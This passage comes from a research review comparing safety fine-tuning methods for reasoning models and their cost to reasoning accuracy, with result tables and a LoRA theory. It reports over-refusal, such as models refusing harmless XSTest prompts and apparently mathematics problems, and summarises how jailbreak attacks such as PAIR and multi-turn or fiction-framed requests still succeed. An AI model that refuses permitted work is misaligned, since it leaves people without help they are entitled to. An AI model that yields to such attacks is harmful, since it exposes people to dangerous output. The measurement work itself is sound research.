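L = L(text) + 0.2 × L(classifier) + 0.2 × L(masked)

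L(text) is the ordinary SFT loss. For L(classifier), two small classifiers predict from the model's internal activations whether the request is harmful. One uses the request and the restatement, and the other uses only the restatement. Their errors also adjust the model's weights, so that the activations distinguish harmful requests more clearly. The team discards the classifiers after training. L(masked) trains the model to produce the key sentence from its restatement, with the original request hidden. The team adds L(classifier) and L(masked) after 60% of the training, because adding them earlier interfered with learning the traces.

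SafeKey lowered R1-7B's average harmful-answer rate to 17.8%, from 25.6% with ordinary SFT on the same data. The model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge was about the same, at 68.6% with SafeKey and 68.2% with ordinary SFT.

### The reported scores

The training was gentle in all five papers. Learning rates were between a fifth and a tenth of the one Huang and colleagues used.

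| | Harmful requests | Harmless examples | Training | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | None | Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 1e-5 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | None | SFT, 1 epoch | 5e-6 |
| R1-ACT | 900 | 100 | LoRA on compressed weights, 15 epochs | 1e-5 |
| SafePath | 400 (7B) or 40 (8B) | None (7B) or 40 (8B) | SFT on the cue, 100 or 20 steps | 1e-5 |
| SafeKey | 1,000 | 915 | Full fine-tuning, 10 epochs (7B) or 5 | 1e-5 |

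The next table shows each model's average reasoning accuracy and harmful-answer rate before and after training, in percent. The harmful-answer rates are rounded to whole numbers. The papers used different tests and judges, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable. The reasoning averages for RealSafe-R1 leave out TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The harmful-answer rates for RealSafe-R1 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and those for SafePath come from BeaverTails. The other harmful-answer rates are averages over several tests.

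| | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, reasoning | 44.2 → 43.0 | 60.4 → 57.4 | 56.3 → 55.2 | 70.2 → 68.8 | 74.8 → 76.1 |
| STAR-1, harmful answers | 64 → 10 | 55 → 7 | 44 → 5 | 36 → 4 | 32 → 4 |
| RealSafe-R1, reasoning | 40.8 → 38.8 | 59.5 → 58.5 | 55.4 → 54.6 | 68.0 → 69.1 | 71.0 → 69.9 |
| RealSafe-R1, harmful answers | 19 → 7 | 35 → 11 | 44 → 19 | 48 → 26 | 50 → 32 |
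| R1-ACT, reasoning | 36.1 → 36.3 | 72.6 → 69.5 | 58.1 → 59.8 | 74.4 → 74.6 | – |
| R1-ACT, harmful answers | 75 → 10 | 79 → 17 | 79 → 10 | 75 → 11 | – |
| SafePath, reasoning | – | 60.8 → 60.0 | 57.9 → 56.2 | – | – |
| SafePath, harmful answers | – | 41 → 13 | 36 → 8 | – | – |
| SafeKey, reasoning | – | 66.9 → 68.6 | 66.7 → 67.1 | 80.2 → 80.6 | – |
| SafeKey, harmful answers | – | 52 → 18 | 50 → 16 | 37 → 11 | – |

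Reasoning accuracy fell in 11 of the 19 comparisons and rose in 8, and the average change was a loss of about half a point. The largest loss was 3.1 points. Fine-tuning s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal had lowered its accuracy by 30.9 points, so a loss that large is avoidable, at least in DeepSeek's distilled models.

These papers can't show that the method of making the examples prevented the loss, because the learning rate and, in most cases, the target model also differed from those in Huang and colleagues' experiments. None of them trained s1.1-32B or LIMO-32B, the two models that lost 7 to 8 points with SafeChain.

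### Losses too small to detect

The scores are not precise enough to distinguish a tax of zero from a tax of one or two points. STAR-1, for example, reports single-run scores for five models. The 14B model lost 5.5 points on both GPQA and HumanEval, while the 32B model gained 5.0 on GPQA and 7.4 on HumanEval. There is no obvious reason why the same thousand examples would harm one model and help the other, so most of these differences are probably noise.

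If the errors on different tests are independent, the standard error of the change in one model's five-test average is about 2 points, mostly because AIME has only 30 problems. Averaged over all five models, the change is −1.1 points, with a 95% range of roughly ±1.8. Wang and colleagues are right to call the loss small, but the true change could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a slight gain.

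An experiment by In and colleagues shows how unstable AIME scores are. They added their one-sentence instruction to the prompt without changing any model weights. A 7B model trained on SafeChain then solved 14 problems instead of 5, while the original R1-7B solved 8 instead of 13.

### The choice of tests

Whether a paper reports a loss can depend on which tests its authors run and how they average the scores. Zhang and colleagues include TruthfulQA in their average of "general" benchmarks. Safety fine-tuning raised that score by 3 to 8 points, perhaps because a more cautious model repeats fewer falsehoods. The average rises at four of the five model sizes when TruthfulQA is included, but falls at four of the five when it is left out.

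RealSafe-R1's clearest sign of a loss is in coding. On the 166 problems from LiveCodeBench, the five models solved 3, 6, 5, 3 and 1 fewer problems after training. Each drop on its own could be chance. If training had no effect, all five models would still do worse about 1 time in 32. But there are four reasoning tests, and the chance that all five models would do worse on at least one of them is closer to 1 in 8. The coding results are therefore weak evidence of a small loss, although the paper's title says "without Compromising Reasoning Capability".

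SafeKey has the best reasoning results of the five, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it on AIME or GPQA. They used MATH-500, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The 14B model already scored 90.0% on MATH-500 before safety fine-tuning, so that test was probably too easy to reveal a loss.

In and colleagues did test AIME, but they cut off every answer at 8,000 tokens. A problem that takes the model more tokens than that counts as wrong both before and after safety fine-tuning, which could hide a loss on the problems that need the most reasoning. The limit could also hide a loss if training shortened the traces, because more of them would then finish. In and colleagues say that a model's ability is usually clear within the limit.

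### How far the added safety extends

Unlike SafeChain, these five methods made the models much safer, but most of them work less well on disguised harmful requests than on plain ones. R1-7B trained on R1-ACT complied with 6.7% of StrongREJECT requests and 31.6% of WildJailbreak requests. It also accepted a dangerous chemistry request presented as educational, and refused to explain how to kill a Python process.

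RealSafe-R1 at 32B scored 0.00 for harm on plain StrongREJECT requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. When PAIR, an automated attack, repeatedly rewrote the requests to get past the model's refusals, the score was 0.27, still far below the 0.73 before training. SafePath's 0% on StrongREJECT for R1-8B comes from only 60 requests, so the true rate could be as high as 5%. PAIR succeeded against the same model 26.3% of the time.

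Attacks spread over several turns of conversation were even harder to defend against. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on the STAR-1 data with the added harmless examples did not reduce R1-7B's harmful-answer rate on these attacks, which was 42.0% before training and 44.8% after. SafeKey lowered the rate only to 37.8%.

A model can also fail when no single part of the text states the harmful aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., February 2026) tested this on versions of R1-7B trained with STAR-1 and SafePath. Both versions avoided harmful answers whenever the request was explicit. When they had to infer the aim from the material, the STAR-1 model gave harmful answers nearly half the time and the SafePath model a little under a fifth of the time. Both were still safer than the original R1-7B. The STAR-1 examples may have taught the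 model to check the request as the user words it, but not to check again once it has inferred what the request is for.

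## Experiments that change the form of the safety examples

The papers so far differ in their target models, learning rates and safety examples all at once. To find out whether the form of the examples matters, one has to keep the model and the training the same and change only the examples. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, did this with six forms of refusal and four models. (They are not the team that made RealSafe-R1.)

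### Six forms of refusal

The researchers combined 200 harmful questions from HarmBench with 20 jailbreak templates, which are prewritten texts meant to keep a model from refusing. They collected responses in each form to these 4,000 prompts, discarded any that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, and drew 1,000 of the rest at random. Each training set also contained the same 4,000 mathematics problems, with DeepSeek-R1 solutions averaging about 2,300 tokens.

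| Form | Writer | Average tokens | Instruction to the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | DeepSeek-R1 | 566 | None |
| RealSafe | DeepSeek-R1 | 435 | The RealSafe-R1 instruction: watch for obvious risks and refuse explicitly |
| Improved | DeepSeek-R1 | 397 | Refuse at once, even if the request is framed as fiction; put nothing harmful in the trace; begin the answer with "Sorry" |
| Short | GPT-4o | 155 | Consider possible harm in a short, precise trace |
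| Template | GPT-4o | 176 | Check the request against eight fixed categories of harm |
| No trace | Nobody (fixed text) | 17 | An empty trace and a one-sentence refusal |

The target models were R1-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B) and two smaller models from the same family as s1.1-32B. The next table shows their average accuracy (%) on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

| | R1-7B | R1-32B | s1.1-3B | s1.1-14B |
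|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety fine-tuning | 58.4 | 73.7 | 23.9 | 51.2 |
| Default | 59.0 | 72.5 | 22.3 | 49.6 |
| RealSafe | 60.8 | 71.0 | 22.6 | 46.1 |
| Improved | 61.6 | 73.4 | 21.3 | 48.3 |
| Short | 56.9 | 72.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Template | 58.4 | 73.9 | 18.6 | 43.4 |
| No trace | 58.9 | 72.8 | 22.4 | 49.9 |

To test safety, the team used 50 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, rewritten as a persuasive appeal, and rewritten repeatedly by PAIR. In each cell below, the first number is the average rate of harmful answers and the second is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused, both rounded to whole percentages.

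| | R1-7B | R1-32B | s1.1-3B | s1.1-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety fine-tuning | 63 / 1 | 56 / 2 | 81 / 4 | 82 / 1 |
| Default | 38 / 6 | 31 / 1 | 17 / 7 | 38 / 4 |
| RealSafe | 9 / 15 | 7 / 11 | 7 / 12 | 9 / 6 |
| Improved | 5 / 14 | 5 / 15 | 5 / 14 | 5 / 12 |
| Short | 5 / 11 | 7 / 15 | 3 / 26 | 7 / 11 |
| Template | 5 / 16 | 6 / 16 | 1 / 36 | 4 / 19 |
| No trace | 41 / 5 | 9 / 5 | 13 / 19 | 7 / 13 |

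Training on the longest traces produced the least safe models, except on R1-7B, where training without traces was even less safe. To find out why, the team read 100 harmful responses from models trained on the default form. Most often, the model never treated the request as harmful in its trace. In other cases, it wrote out harmful details while deliberating, or decided to refuse and then complied.

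The training examples had similar faults, although they had passed the Llama Guard filter. In one, the user asks a character with no morals how to hire a hitman, and the trace includes a plan for a sarcastic reply in character before the decision to refuse. The improved instruction rules out such passages. Training on examples written with it lowered PAIR's average success rate across the four models from 77% to 7%. Jiang and colleagues also filtered SafeChain with Llama Guard but gave the model that wrote the examples no special safety instruction, which may be why their trained models stayed fairly unsafe.

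### Long traces or short ones

On the two DeepSeek models, no form of safety example clearly changed average reasoning accuracy. The largest changes were a gain of 3.2 points and a loss of 2.7 points. The standard error of such a change is about 2.5 points, mostly because of AIME.

The s1.1 models lost accuracy with every form, and lost the most with short and template traces. The 14B model lost 6.4 points with short traces and 7.8 with template traces, compared with 1.6 to 5.1 with the three longer forms. After training on template traces, it solved 31 of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems, down from 47. The 3B model solved 60 fewer MATH-500 problems with template traces, 48 fewer with short traces, and 16 to 25 fewer with the other forms.

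Length was not the only difference between the forms, so these results don't establish that longer traces protect reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the three longer forms, while GPT-4o wrote the short and template ones. All four target models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the short traces may have done more damage because their style was unfamiliar. Length also doesn't explain the result for the no-trace form, which was by far the shortest but lowered the s1.1 models' scores by only 1.3 to 1.5 points. One possible reason is that a model learns a fixed sentence quickly, and more training on it then hardly changes the weights.

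R1-32B's results on MATH-500 suggest the opposite. It scored 92.2% before training, 91.2% after short traces and 90.6% after template traces, but only 79.8% to 85.6% after the longer forms. Those larger drops amount to 33 to 62 of the 500 problems, too many to be noise. They are hard to interpret because the same models did about as well as before on AIME and slightly better on LiveCodeBench, both of which are harder.

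Zhang, Loye and colleagues claim only that short traces make a model about as safe as long ones and are easier to learn. They tested this by training R1-7B and s1.1-3B at three learning rates, from 5e-6 to 2e-5, for one, three and five epochs. This partly fills a gap in the evidence, since Huang and colleagues had tried only one recipe. Short and template traces worked at the lowest learning rates and with little training, while the improved traces needed more. R1-7B's reasoning barely changed at any of these settings, but s1.1-3B's consistently got worse.

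The researchers suggest that R1-7B is more robust because it learned to reason from far more examples than the s1.1 models. Size can't be the whole explanation, since s1.1-14B is twice as large as R1-7B and lost more reasoning ability. In a revised version of their paper, Zhang, Loye and colleagues also trained R1-7B at 5e-5, the learning rate used in *Safety Tax*, and at 1e-4. At these higher rates, even R1-7B's reasoning declined markedly, and the model was less safe than at 5e-6.

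In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on three existing datasets to compare them. They used five epochs of full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5e-5, the same harsh recipe as in *Safety Tax*, an earlier paper led by Huang.

| | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
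| s1.1-7B before safety fine-tuning | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| + STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 |
| + R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 |
| + DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 |

STAR-1, which has the longest traces of the three, did the least damage, but it still lowered the model's score by 17 points. In the STAR-1 paper, the same examples lowered the scores of DeepSeek's distilled models by at most 3 points. The form of the examples matters a good deal here, but the model and the training recipe seem to matter at least as much.

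The differences between datasets nearly disappear under milder training. In *THINKSAFE*, a paper on safety examples that the target model writes itself, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also trained seven models on older datasets. They used LoRA but otherwise kept each dataset's original settings. The models came from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On average, reasoning accuracy fell by 1.5 points with DirectRefusal, which has six-word traces, by 1.5 points with SafeChain, which has traces of several hundred words, and by 0.9 points with STAR-1.

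Longer traces therefore seem to protect reasoning when the target model is fragile and the training is harsh. The evidence that shorter traces protect reasoning is weaker, since it comes mainly from R1-32B's MATH-500 scores.

### Refusals without a trace

The results for the no-trace form changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, training on this form did little harm to reasoning but failed to make R1-7B safe. PAIR attacks succeeded 68% of the time after training, compared with 66% before. The trained model left the trace empty and refused when it recognised a request as harmful, but otherwise it wrote a trace as usual and could go on to comply.

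The revised version reports new training runs on a partly different set of models, and in these runs the no-trace form greatly reduced reasoning scores. R1-32B fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500, and Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench. The first version had reported 85.2% for R1-32B on MATH-500 with the no-trace form. Zhang, Loye and colleagues now conclude that a model needs at least a little reasoning to refuse safely. The harmless examples may explain the discrepancy, since the first version used 4,000 mathematics problems in its main experiments, while the revised version describes mixing in only 100 harmless examples. If that is the reason, long solutions to harmless problems can offset the effect of empty traces.

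In a more controlled test, Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning trace from every refusal in their own safety examples but left the full traces on harmless prompts, so the writer, the prompts and the answers stayed the same. Their safety score averages the harmful-answer rates on three tests with the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better.

| | Reasoning, with traces | Reasoning, without | Safety score, with traces | Safety score, without |
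|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.57 | 64.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.0 | 42.0 | 29.6 | 27.0 |

The DeepSeek model scored 67.68 before any safety fine-tuning, so the version with traces lost almost nothing and the version without them lost about 3.6 points. A loss of 3.6 points is close to the smallest these tests can detect, and the 2-point difference for Qwen3-0.6B could easily be chance. The effect on safety is clearer in the DeepSeek family, where the 7B model's score also worsened, from 29.5 to 44.4.

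Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained to think about harmless prompts but not harmful ones has to switch between two modes, which may disrupt its usual reasoning. They add that the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. The experiment does show that full reasoning traces on harmless prompts may not be enough to prevent a loss of reasoning ability, at least in the 8B model.

### How many examples

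Xie and colleagues also varied the number of DirectRefusal examples, using 100, 300 and 600. The accuracy of s1.1-7B fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. These appear to be MATH-500 scores. If so, even 100 examples lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from 81.4% before safety fine-tuning. In another experiment in the paper, a model trained on 600 unmodified examples scored 29.0%, so individual figures may be off by ten points or more. The decline from 100 to 600 examples is much larger than that.

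More examples also mean more updates to the weights if the number of epochs stays the same, so either could have caused the loss of reasoning ability. Training on 100 examples for six times as many epochs would help to separate the two effects. Adding safety examples doesn't always harm reasoning. R1-7B's reasoning accuracy stayed stable when Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained it on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples in their revised study.

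A model needs very few examples to start refusing. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each dataset. The safe-response rates in the table are averages over three tests of harmful requests, including StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Training data | Examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 100.0 |
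| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 43.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

The paper takes this as a sign that safety training activates knowledge the model already has. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what is harmful. But the model trained on ten STAR-1 examples refused 70% of the harmless prompts (last column), which suggests that the model may instead have mostly learned to refuse anything that sounds alarming.

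The paper reports only safety and over-refusal scores for these models, so we don't know whether ten examples leave the model's reasoning intact. If they do, they would be an easy way to avoid the tax.

### Over-refusal and harmless examples

The full R1-ACT dataset includes 100 harmless prompts with real answers, and the model trained on it answered 81.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The model trained on the ten-example sample, which contained only harmful requests, answered 43.8%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the harmless examples. In those, the model judges the request harmless and goes on to help, so it has to learn that the harm assessment can lead to either an answer or a refusal. In the ten harmful examples, the assessment always leads to a refusal.

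The comparison also changes the number of examples from 10 to 959, which may account for part of the gap. STAR-1 has no harmless examples in its main set, but the share of harmless prompts answered still rose 19 points when the number of STAR-1 examples went from 10 to 1,000, while with DirectRefusal the share hardly changed.

Experiments that add or remove only the harmless data give stronger evidence. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues left out the 4,000 mathematics problems, over-refusal rose quickly with more epochs or higher learning rates, especially with short and template traces. In the revised study, they compared R1-7B fine-tuned with and without 100 harmless examples. Without them, the model gave harmful answers to 1.3% to 2.0% of the requests, depending on the form of trace, but refused up to 54.7% of harmless prompts. Adding the examples greatly reduced over-refusal but raised the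 harmful-answer rate to between 4.0% and 7.3%.

Surprisingly, reasoning accuracy was about the same with and without the 4,000 harmless mathematics problems in both comparisons. The researchers guess that 1,000 safety examples involve too few updates to do much damage. Similarly, In and colleagues had found that 100 harmless examples hardly changed reasoning. Harmless examples therefore seem mainly to prevent over-refusal, and any protection they give to reasoning probably depends on how damaging the refusals are.

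Harmless examples work best when they look like harmful ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept a set of harmful training prompts fixed and added an equal number of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts fell from about a third to about 15%. However, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with one way of choosing the harmful prompts and from 3.1% to 7.9% with another.

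*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) points to the same conclusion with far less data. A refusal trigger is a cue in the harmful training requests that the model comes to associate with refusing, even if the cue is harmless. In chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, 248 harmless examples written around such triggers led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Alpaca examples share few cues with harmful requests, so a model can learn to answer them and still refuse whenever it meets a trigger.

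The form of the trace also affects over-refusal. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the seven models refused an average of 45% of harmless XSTest prompts after training on DirectRefusal, 9% after STAR-1 and 1% after SafeChain. SafeChain is the only one of the three that includes harmless prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to trace length alone. In the first study by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, s1.1-3B refused 26% of the prompts after training on short traces and 36% after template traces, but only 12% to 14% after the RealSafe and improved traces. Their test may exaggerate this gap because it stopped each response after 256 tokens, before a model that reasons at length would have reached its refusal.

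### How the wrong answers arise

A lower score can mean that the model refused the problem, stopped thinking too early, gave its answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read, or reasoned badly. None of these papers sorts the wrong answers by cause, but some of the scores give clues about the cause.

Refusals probably explain much of the damage that DirectRefusal did to s1.1-7B. Xie and colleagues compared the model's MATH-500 responses before and after training and found little overlap in wording, which they attributed to the model repeating refusal phrases it had learned. This implies that the model was refusing mathematics problems, as R1-8B did after training on the blunter cues in the SafePath paper.

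However, over-refusal on XSTest doesn't show whether this is happening. After LoRA training on DirectRefusal, Qwen3-8B refused 38% of the XSTest prompts that are harmless but contain alarming words, yet its average reasoning score rose by 1.9 points.

The MMLU-Pro scores suggest that many answers were missing. Most of its questions have ten options, so guessing every time would score about 10%. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on 12,032 questions. Poor reasoning alone can't explain a score that far below chance, so the model must have failed to give a usable answer to more than half of the questions. It may have learned this from R1-ACT, whose harmful examples, nearly 90% of the set, end without an answer. Another likely cause is the evaluation's limit of 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together. That limit may have hurt the model even before safety fine-tuning, when it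 scored 28.7%, half the score of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Answer format could explain R1-32B's odd results on MATH-500. R1-7B showed the same pattern in an experiment with 400 improved traces instead of 1,000. Its MATH-500 score fell from 93.0% before training to 80.0%, while its AIME score rose from 49.2% to 55.0%. If training had damaged its mathematical reasoning, its score on AIME, the harder test, should have fallen too. AIME answers are whole numbers, which a program can easily recognise, whereas MATH-500 answers include fractions, intervals and algebraic expressions that can be written in several ways. If the long traces changed how the model presents its answers, the scoring program might miss correct answers only on MATH-500.

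There is less evidence about shortened traces. The refusals in the study by Zhang, Loye and colleagues averaged between 17 and 566 tokens, much shorter than the mathematics solutions, so models could plausibly learn to write less. The study does not report the length of traces on mathematics problems before and after training, which would be needed to test this.

The most likely case of a real loss of reasoning ability is s1.1-14B after training on safety examples with template traces. It had just trained on 4,000 worked mathematics problems, so it is unlikely to have started refusing them, and it had at least 30,000 tokens for each response. It still lost about 11 points on AIME and 10 on LiveCodeBench. The no-trace version, trained on the same mathematics problems, lost only about 2 points on each, so the template traces themselves probably caused most of the loss.

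## Experiments that change how much of the model is updated

Besides changing the safety examples, researchers can reduce the loss of reasoning ability by updating less of the model. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three DeepSeek-R1 models on DirectRefusal, one of the most damaging datasets, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. They report that this made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, with almost no loss of reasoning ability.

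### Why a small update might be enough

Earlier research on chat models found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. The activations at any point in a model are a list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern in that list. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. If reasoning models work the same way, safety fine-tuning only has to produce this direction in response to harmful requests.

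LoRA can make that kind of change. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only A and B. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and the constant α sets its strength. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so for an input x the correction adds

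α b (a·x)

The number a·x measures how strongly the input contains the pattern a, and the correction adds the pattern b in proportion to that number. Ideally, a would match harmful requests and b would trigger a refusal. For a mathematics problem, a·x would be near zero, so the correction would have almost no effect.

Full fine-tuning makes a much more complicated change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, which counts a matrix's directions in proportion to their strength. If the strengths (the singular values) are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest,

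stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03, because one direction dominates. Four equal strengths would give a stable rank of 4. The difference between the fully fine-tuned and original weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (R1-14B) had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. That is high for learning a fixed refusal, although the maximum for most of these matrices is 5,120.

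They conjecture that the unnecessary directions interfere with weights that reasoning depends on. The stable rank alone can't show this, because a change could spread over many directions without doing harm.

### LoRA on DirectRefusal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B with full fine-tuning for five epochs and with LoRA for ten, both at a learning rate of 5e-5. They applied rank-1 LoRA only to the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. After each epoch, they tested the model on AIME 2024, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP, with eight answers per question.

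Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but less accurate in mathematics, science and coding. LoRA made them about as safe on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and their accuracy stayed close to the original. The paper shows these scores only in plots, without exact figures. It reports slight drops for R1-8B on AIME and for R1-14B on AIME and both coding tests, while R1-7B did somewhat better than before.

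Testing every epoch makes this a better comparison than most, because LoRA's advantage doesn't depend on when training stops. But both methods used only one learning rate, the one used in *Safety Tax*. Zhang, Loye and colleagues had found that R1-7B lost much more reasoning ability at that rate than at lower ones, though they used different safety data. A lower learning rate might therefore have protected reasoning as well as LoRA did, but the experiment didn't test one.

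LoRA probably preserved some accuracy by keeping models willing to answer. The standard software for the coding tests starts each response with a sentence announcing a Python solution. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it made fully fine-tuned models write code when they would otherwise often refuse. The sentence also made reasoning models skip their reasoning traces. They suspect it explains the odd coding scores in the SafeChain paper, where R1-7B's HumanEval score jumped after safety fine-tuning.

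They did not measure over-refusal, and LoRA probably doesn't prevent it. When Lee and colleagues trained models on DirectRefusal with LoRA, the models kept most of their reasoning accuracy but refused nearly half of the harmless XSTest prompts.

### How small the update can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the LoRA settings on R1-14B and compared the settings by their Pareto frontiers. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint from the same setting is at least as good on both safety and reasoning and better on at least one.

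| What they varied | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 and higher ranks | Rank 1 was best on AIME and close to best on GPQA |
| Modules | MLP only, or MLP and attention | About equal |
| Parts of the MLP | Up, gate or down projection, or all three | The up projection alone was better than all three; gate or down alone was worse |
| Layers (of 48) | 5–20, 17–32 or 25–40 | The middle group was best |

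The up projection is the matrix that expands each token's representation at the start of the MLP. Training only this matrix in the 16 middle layers worked as well on AIME and GPQA as training it in all 48 layers, and slightly less well on the coding tests. At rank 1, training the 16 layers involves about 300,000 adjustable values, compared with more than 14 billion in the full model.

The result for the middle layers fits earlier findings that refusal-related directions are clearest there. No similar finding explains the advantage of the up projection, and the researchers leave the question open. AIME is so small a test that settings with similar scores could easily change rank in another run. The finding that a very small update was enough is more reliable.

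SafeReAct, proposed in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, also makes only a small update. It trains LoRA corrections in a few layers so that the model's activations on harmful prompts trigger its old safety behavior again. The paper reports much better safety in four reasoning models without a loss of reasoning performance. According to a talk on the method, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, the training needs only harmful prompts, with no safe responses for the model to imitate. The method's premise is that reasoning training masks the chat model's safety mechanisms without deleting them. If that is right, the model has little to learn from safety fine-tuning, which would explain why a tiny correction is enough.

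### A linear model of forgetting

To explain why LoRA protects reasoning, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a much simpler system, a single weight matrix W that learns two tasks by linear regression. The base task stands for reasoning and the fine-tuning task for safety. Each task has its own subspace, a set of directions that carry its useful signal, and its inputs contain weak noise in all other directions. The correct output depends only on the signal, through an ideal weight matrix Θ. The expected squared error on a task is then

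L(W) = s² ‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ² ‖P⊥W‖²

Here P keeps the part of a matrix inside the task's subspace, P⊥ keeps the rest, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The signal has variance s² and the noise has variance σ². The first term is the error on the signal, and the second penalises weights outside the subspace because they make the output respond to noise.

The theory makes four main assumptions:

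- The subspaces for reasoning and safety are orthogonal, so they have no direction in common.
- Training starts from the ideal reasoning weights.
- A model that always outputs zero has the same error, C, on both tasks.
- The noise is weak enough that learning any safety direction reduces the error more than removing a reasoning direction does.

Full fine-tuning on the safety task leaves the model with only the ideal safety weights. The reasoning weights lie outside the safety subspace, so they only add noise on safety inputs, and training removes them. Reasoning error then rises to at least C, as if the model had never learned to reason.

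LoRA can't remove everything, because its correction has a limited rank. If that rank is at least as high as the safety task requires, LoRA first learns the safety task and then uses any remaining rank to delete the strongest reasoning directions. The overshoot Δ is this remaining rank. The theorem says that, apart from a small term due to noise,

reasoning error ≤ C × Δ / (intrinsic dimension of reasoning)

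The intrinsic dimension is the stable rank of the ideal reasoning weights. A skill that uses many directions about equally loses little when LoRA deletes a few of them. The table shows the bound for three intrinsic dimensions from the paper, assuming that safety needs one direction and LoRA has rank 5, which gives an overshoot of 4.

| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Bound with an overshoot of 4 |
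|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.33 C |
| 15.5 | 0.26 C |
| 118.5 | 0.03 C |

The first bound gives no protection, since deleting every reasoning direction would cause a loss of only C. In the last case, at least 97% of the skill survives by this measure. Too low a rank r limits how well the model learns the safety task, because the safety error is at least C(1 − r/D), where D is the task's intrinsic dimension. In theory, LoRA is therefore better suited to cases where the new task is simple and the old skill is complex.

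The result for full fine-tuning holds only if training runs until the weights stop changing. Suppose the safety signal has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.01, and gradient descent takes steps of size 0.25. Each step then halves the remaining error in the safety weights but shrinks the reasoning weights by only 0.5%. After ten steps, only 0.1% of the error in the safety weights is left, and the reasoning weights still have 95% of their strength. In this linear model, stopping early would protect reasoning without LoRA. The theory alone therefore doesn't explain why a few epochs of full fine-tuning do so much damage to real models.

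The assumption of orthogonal tasks also excludes a likely cause of the real loss, which is that learning to refuse harmful requests makes the model refuse mathematics problems too. Real models do this after training on DirectRefusal, but the linear model can't, because its safety weights have no effect on the signal in a reasoning problem. In a real model, harmful requests and mathematics problems pass through the same layers and share the format of a trace followed by an answer. A real model also has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so small corrections in several layers can add up to a complicated change in behavior.

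### A failure, and a conflicting result, on chat models

The theory predicts that LoRA will work less well when the skill to be preserved has a low intrinsic dimension. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, where the skill at risk was following instructions. LoRA no longer avoided the trade-off, which they take as support for the theory.

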